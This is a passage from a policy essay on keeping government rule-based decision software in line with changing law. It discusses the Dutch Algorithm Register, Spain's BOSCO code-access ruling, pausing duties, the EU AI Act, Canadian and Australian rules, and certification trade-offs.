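Both the California and the SSA procedures begin when officials notice a change. A public register with the right information could let outsiders notice it too. The Dutch Algorithm Register has an entry for a program that helps the municipality of Rijswijk decide on social assistance. The entry lists the supplier, Centric, and the statutes that the program applies. It also states that someone regularly checks whether the rules are correct and up to date, and that people make any changes by hand.

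The entry has no information on who checks the rules, when they last did so or which court rulings they considered. Its contact is the town hall's general email address, and the field for an impact assessment is empty. The date at the top, 23 January 2026, is when someone last edited the entry. Two of the links to statutes lead to the text as it stood on 1 January 2023, and a third to a version from February 2019. The developers may have last checked the program against those versions, or someone may just have happened to copy those links.

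The register is still useful. A lawyer who wins an important case on social assistance can find municipalities that use such software and ask whether they have updated it. The register would be much better at exposing outdated rules if it also listed the post responsible for the rule set, the date of the last legal check, the latest ruling considered and any rule currently in doubt. The date would be useful only if someone had actually done the check, since an official can enter a new date without doing one.

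### BOSCO and the right to see the code

A description of a program may also be wrong or incomplete. That was the central issue in a Spanish dispute over BOSCO, the software that determines who gets a subsidy for household electricity. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026), a 2016 court ruling forced the government to tighten the subsidy's rules. Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018, and BOSCO reassessed them.

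An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. Applicants who get a red flag for not meeting the requirements don't learn which one they failed.

Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked for the source code in 2018. In 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld its decision. The courts relied mainly on the state's copyright and the danger that attackers would use the code to reach tax and social security data.

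On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed those decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The judges agreed that the state held copyright in BOSCO but ruled that this did not automatically justify secrecy. They also accepted that disclosure could carry security risks, but found that the government had not described them specifically enough. In favour of disclosure, they considered the importance of the subsidy, the lack of reasons for refusals and the fact that an automated error repeats across cases. They held that a functional description was not enough because only access to the algorithm would let anyone verify in detail that its instructions follow the law.

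The judgment gives Civio a right to BOSCO's code so that it can make that comparison. The judges said transparency may sometimes require access to source code, but they weighed the interests in this particular case and did not establish that everyone may see the code of every public program.

Code access helps most with rules that a description leaves out, like the exception missing from the French family benefits calculator. But it is not always necessary. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation revealed significant errors in BOSCO in 2019, six years before it won the right to the code. In the Australian jobseeker case, comparing the department's written business rules with the amended Act would have been enough.

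Readers also cannot tell from the code alone that the law has changed. They have to know the current statutes and rulings and be looking at the version in use. Civio waited almost seven years for its right to the code, and a single copy would not show later changes. A ministry that wants outsiders to catch outdated rules should publish each new version with its date, the test cases and the legal source of every rule.

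### Stopping the software and reviewing past decisions

Once someone has raised a serious doubt about whether its decisions are lawful, the agency needs a rule for when to stop using the software. If it must first be certain that the decisions are unlawful, it can keep making them while lawyers refine their advice, as happened in Australia. It seems better to pause on written advice that a decision may well be unlawful, at least where the software takes money away from people. The owner could then restart the software by recording why the doubt was unfounded.

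The agency can often keep using part of the program. Van Engers and Boer imagine an immigration law that used to require a passport but now requires only proof of identity. The office might keep its fast computer-assisted procedure for people with passports and let the others go through a manual appeal. This would keep most cases moving, but it would be fairer to send people without passports straight to an official, because those who don't know the law has changed may not appeal.

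Reviewing past decisions depends on records. For less than three weeks in 2008, an ordinary defect, unrelated to any change in the law, sometimes made California's child support calculator use a tax credit of $94 instead of $294. The California Department of Child Support Services estimated that about 10% of the affected calculations were off by more than 1%. It told local agencies how to correct their own cases, so parents in those cases did not have to do anything. Parents who represented themselves had to ask a court adviser whether they needed to act, and lawyers had to recheck their own calculations. The department still prints a warning about the error at the front of its user guide, presumably because it can't identify everyone who used the public calculator.

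### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act may not cover most hand-coded rule sets. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output. The preamble excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined to carry out operations automatically, but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from encoded knowledge. The Act therefore doesn't cover a calculator that works through a fixed formula. It arguably does cover the British Nationality Act program, whose inference engine searched for rules and combined them. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines from 2025 give early medical expert systems as an example of AI. If two programs contain the same legal rules and give the same answers, the Act could still cover one and not the other because of how they were built.

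If a program does count as AI, the Act generally treats it as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or when courts use it to help interpret and apply the law. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it, has to:

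- give the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system on that basis
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last of these comes close to a duty to pause. But the Act does not expressly require deployers to compare a system with new court rulings, and an agency could follow instructions that never mention changes in the law. These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to benefit offices and courts from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

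European data protection law already applies to many rule sets, because it does not depend on whether a program counts as AI. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Tribunal Supremo notes that in 2024 Spain's data protection agency classified BOSCO as making such decisions, although the government described the program as merely auxiliary.

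Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, avoids the problem of definition because it applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment and explicitly lists rule-based systems. Federal departments must publish an impact assessment before using a system and consult their lawyers from the planning stage. They must also check on a schedule that the system's results comply with the legislation behind the programme. A person must make the final decision for systems at the two highest of four impact levels.

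Of these duties, scheduled monitoring for legal compliance is the most relevant to an outdated rule. To do it properly, a department's lawyers would have to check court rulings on the legislation as well as its text. However, the directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, and it does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance. The law can also change between scheduled checks, so a department would do better to check again whenever a relevant ruling appears.

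In Australia, the Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions that would let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. DEWR's delayed safeguards for jobseekers are meant to fit this reform.

Other Australian changes have gone further. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, has a guidance and appeals panel for important issues. Tribunal members must consider the panel's guidance decisions in similar cases, which makes it harder for an agency to dismiss a loss as one member's opinion. The tribunal's president is also responsible for informing ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases. From 10 December 2026, privacy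 law will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. The requirement covers hand-coded software, but a list of the kinds of decisions will not show which version of the law the software applies.

### Cost, delay and false authority

The most obvious objection is cost. Van Engers and Boer point out that maintenance is already the largest part of a computer system's lifetime cost, and that new laws also require new instructions and training for staff. Legal checks and audits would add to that. The objection is weak for a large agency because neglect also costs it money, as it did when DEWR had to review every cancellation and pay compensation. The objection is stronger for a charity with one eviction guide. If certification cost more than the guide itself, the charity might withdraw it, leaving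 tenants without that help.

The requirements can vary with the risk. A small free tool might need only an owner, a visible date of the last legal check and a date when it shuts off automatically, while a program that issues binding decisions should also be tested by outsiders. The regulator can also reduce what producers pay. California's statute makes software producers pay for the analysis of their programs, but the Judicial Council of California (2019) proposed dropping the application fee for certification.

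Another objection is that checks delay corrections. If every change needs a new certificate, the only approved program could still contain a rule months after a court rejected it. California came close to this in 2025, when courts had to use the state's outdated calculator although accurate ones were available. The council's solution was to let courts switch to another certified program. Where no alternative exists, the regulator could allow an urgent correction immediately and test it afterwards.

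Pausing can also hurt people. If Australia stops cancelling benefits, jobseekers keep their income while they wait, but if a California court stops deciding child support cases because its calculator sets amounts 3% too low, a child may receive nothing for months. A temporary order for the slightly wrong amount would be better, if someone corrects it later. A duty to pause should therefore specify what happens in the meantime, depending on whom the delay would harm.

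The risk that certification makes software look more authoritative is harder to dismiss. People rated lawyers' legal answers higher when they knew lawyers had written them. An official certificate might have a similar effect, though none of the experiments described earlier tested one. California's certificate means a program came within 1% on the council's own test cases, but a parent could easily take it to mean that the court will order the amount on the screen.

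The certificates were also misleading in 2025. After the retests, the four updated calculators had certificates valid until 31 March 2026. The state's outdated calculator had one from April 2025 with the same expiry date, so that date didn't show which programs reflected the new tax law. The council can revoke certificates, but this helps only once staff know about a problem. A certificate could also state the date of the law staff tested against and any points of interpretation they left out. A judge or parent who had heard of a later ruling would then know that the certificate did not cover it.
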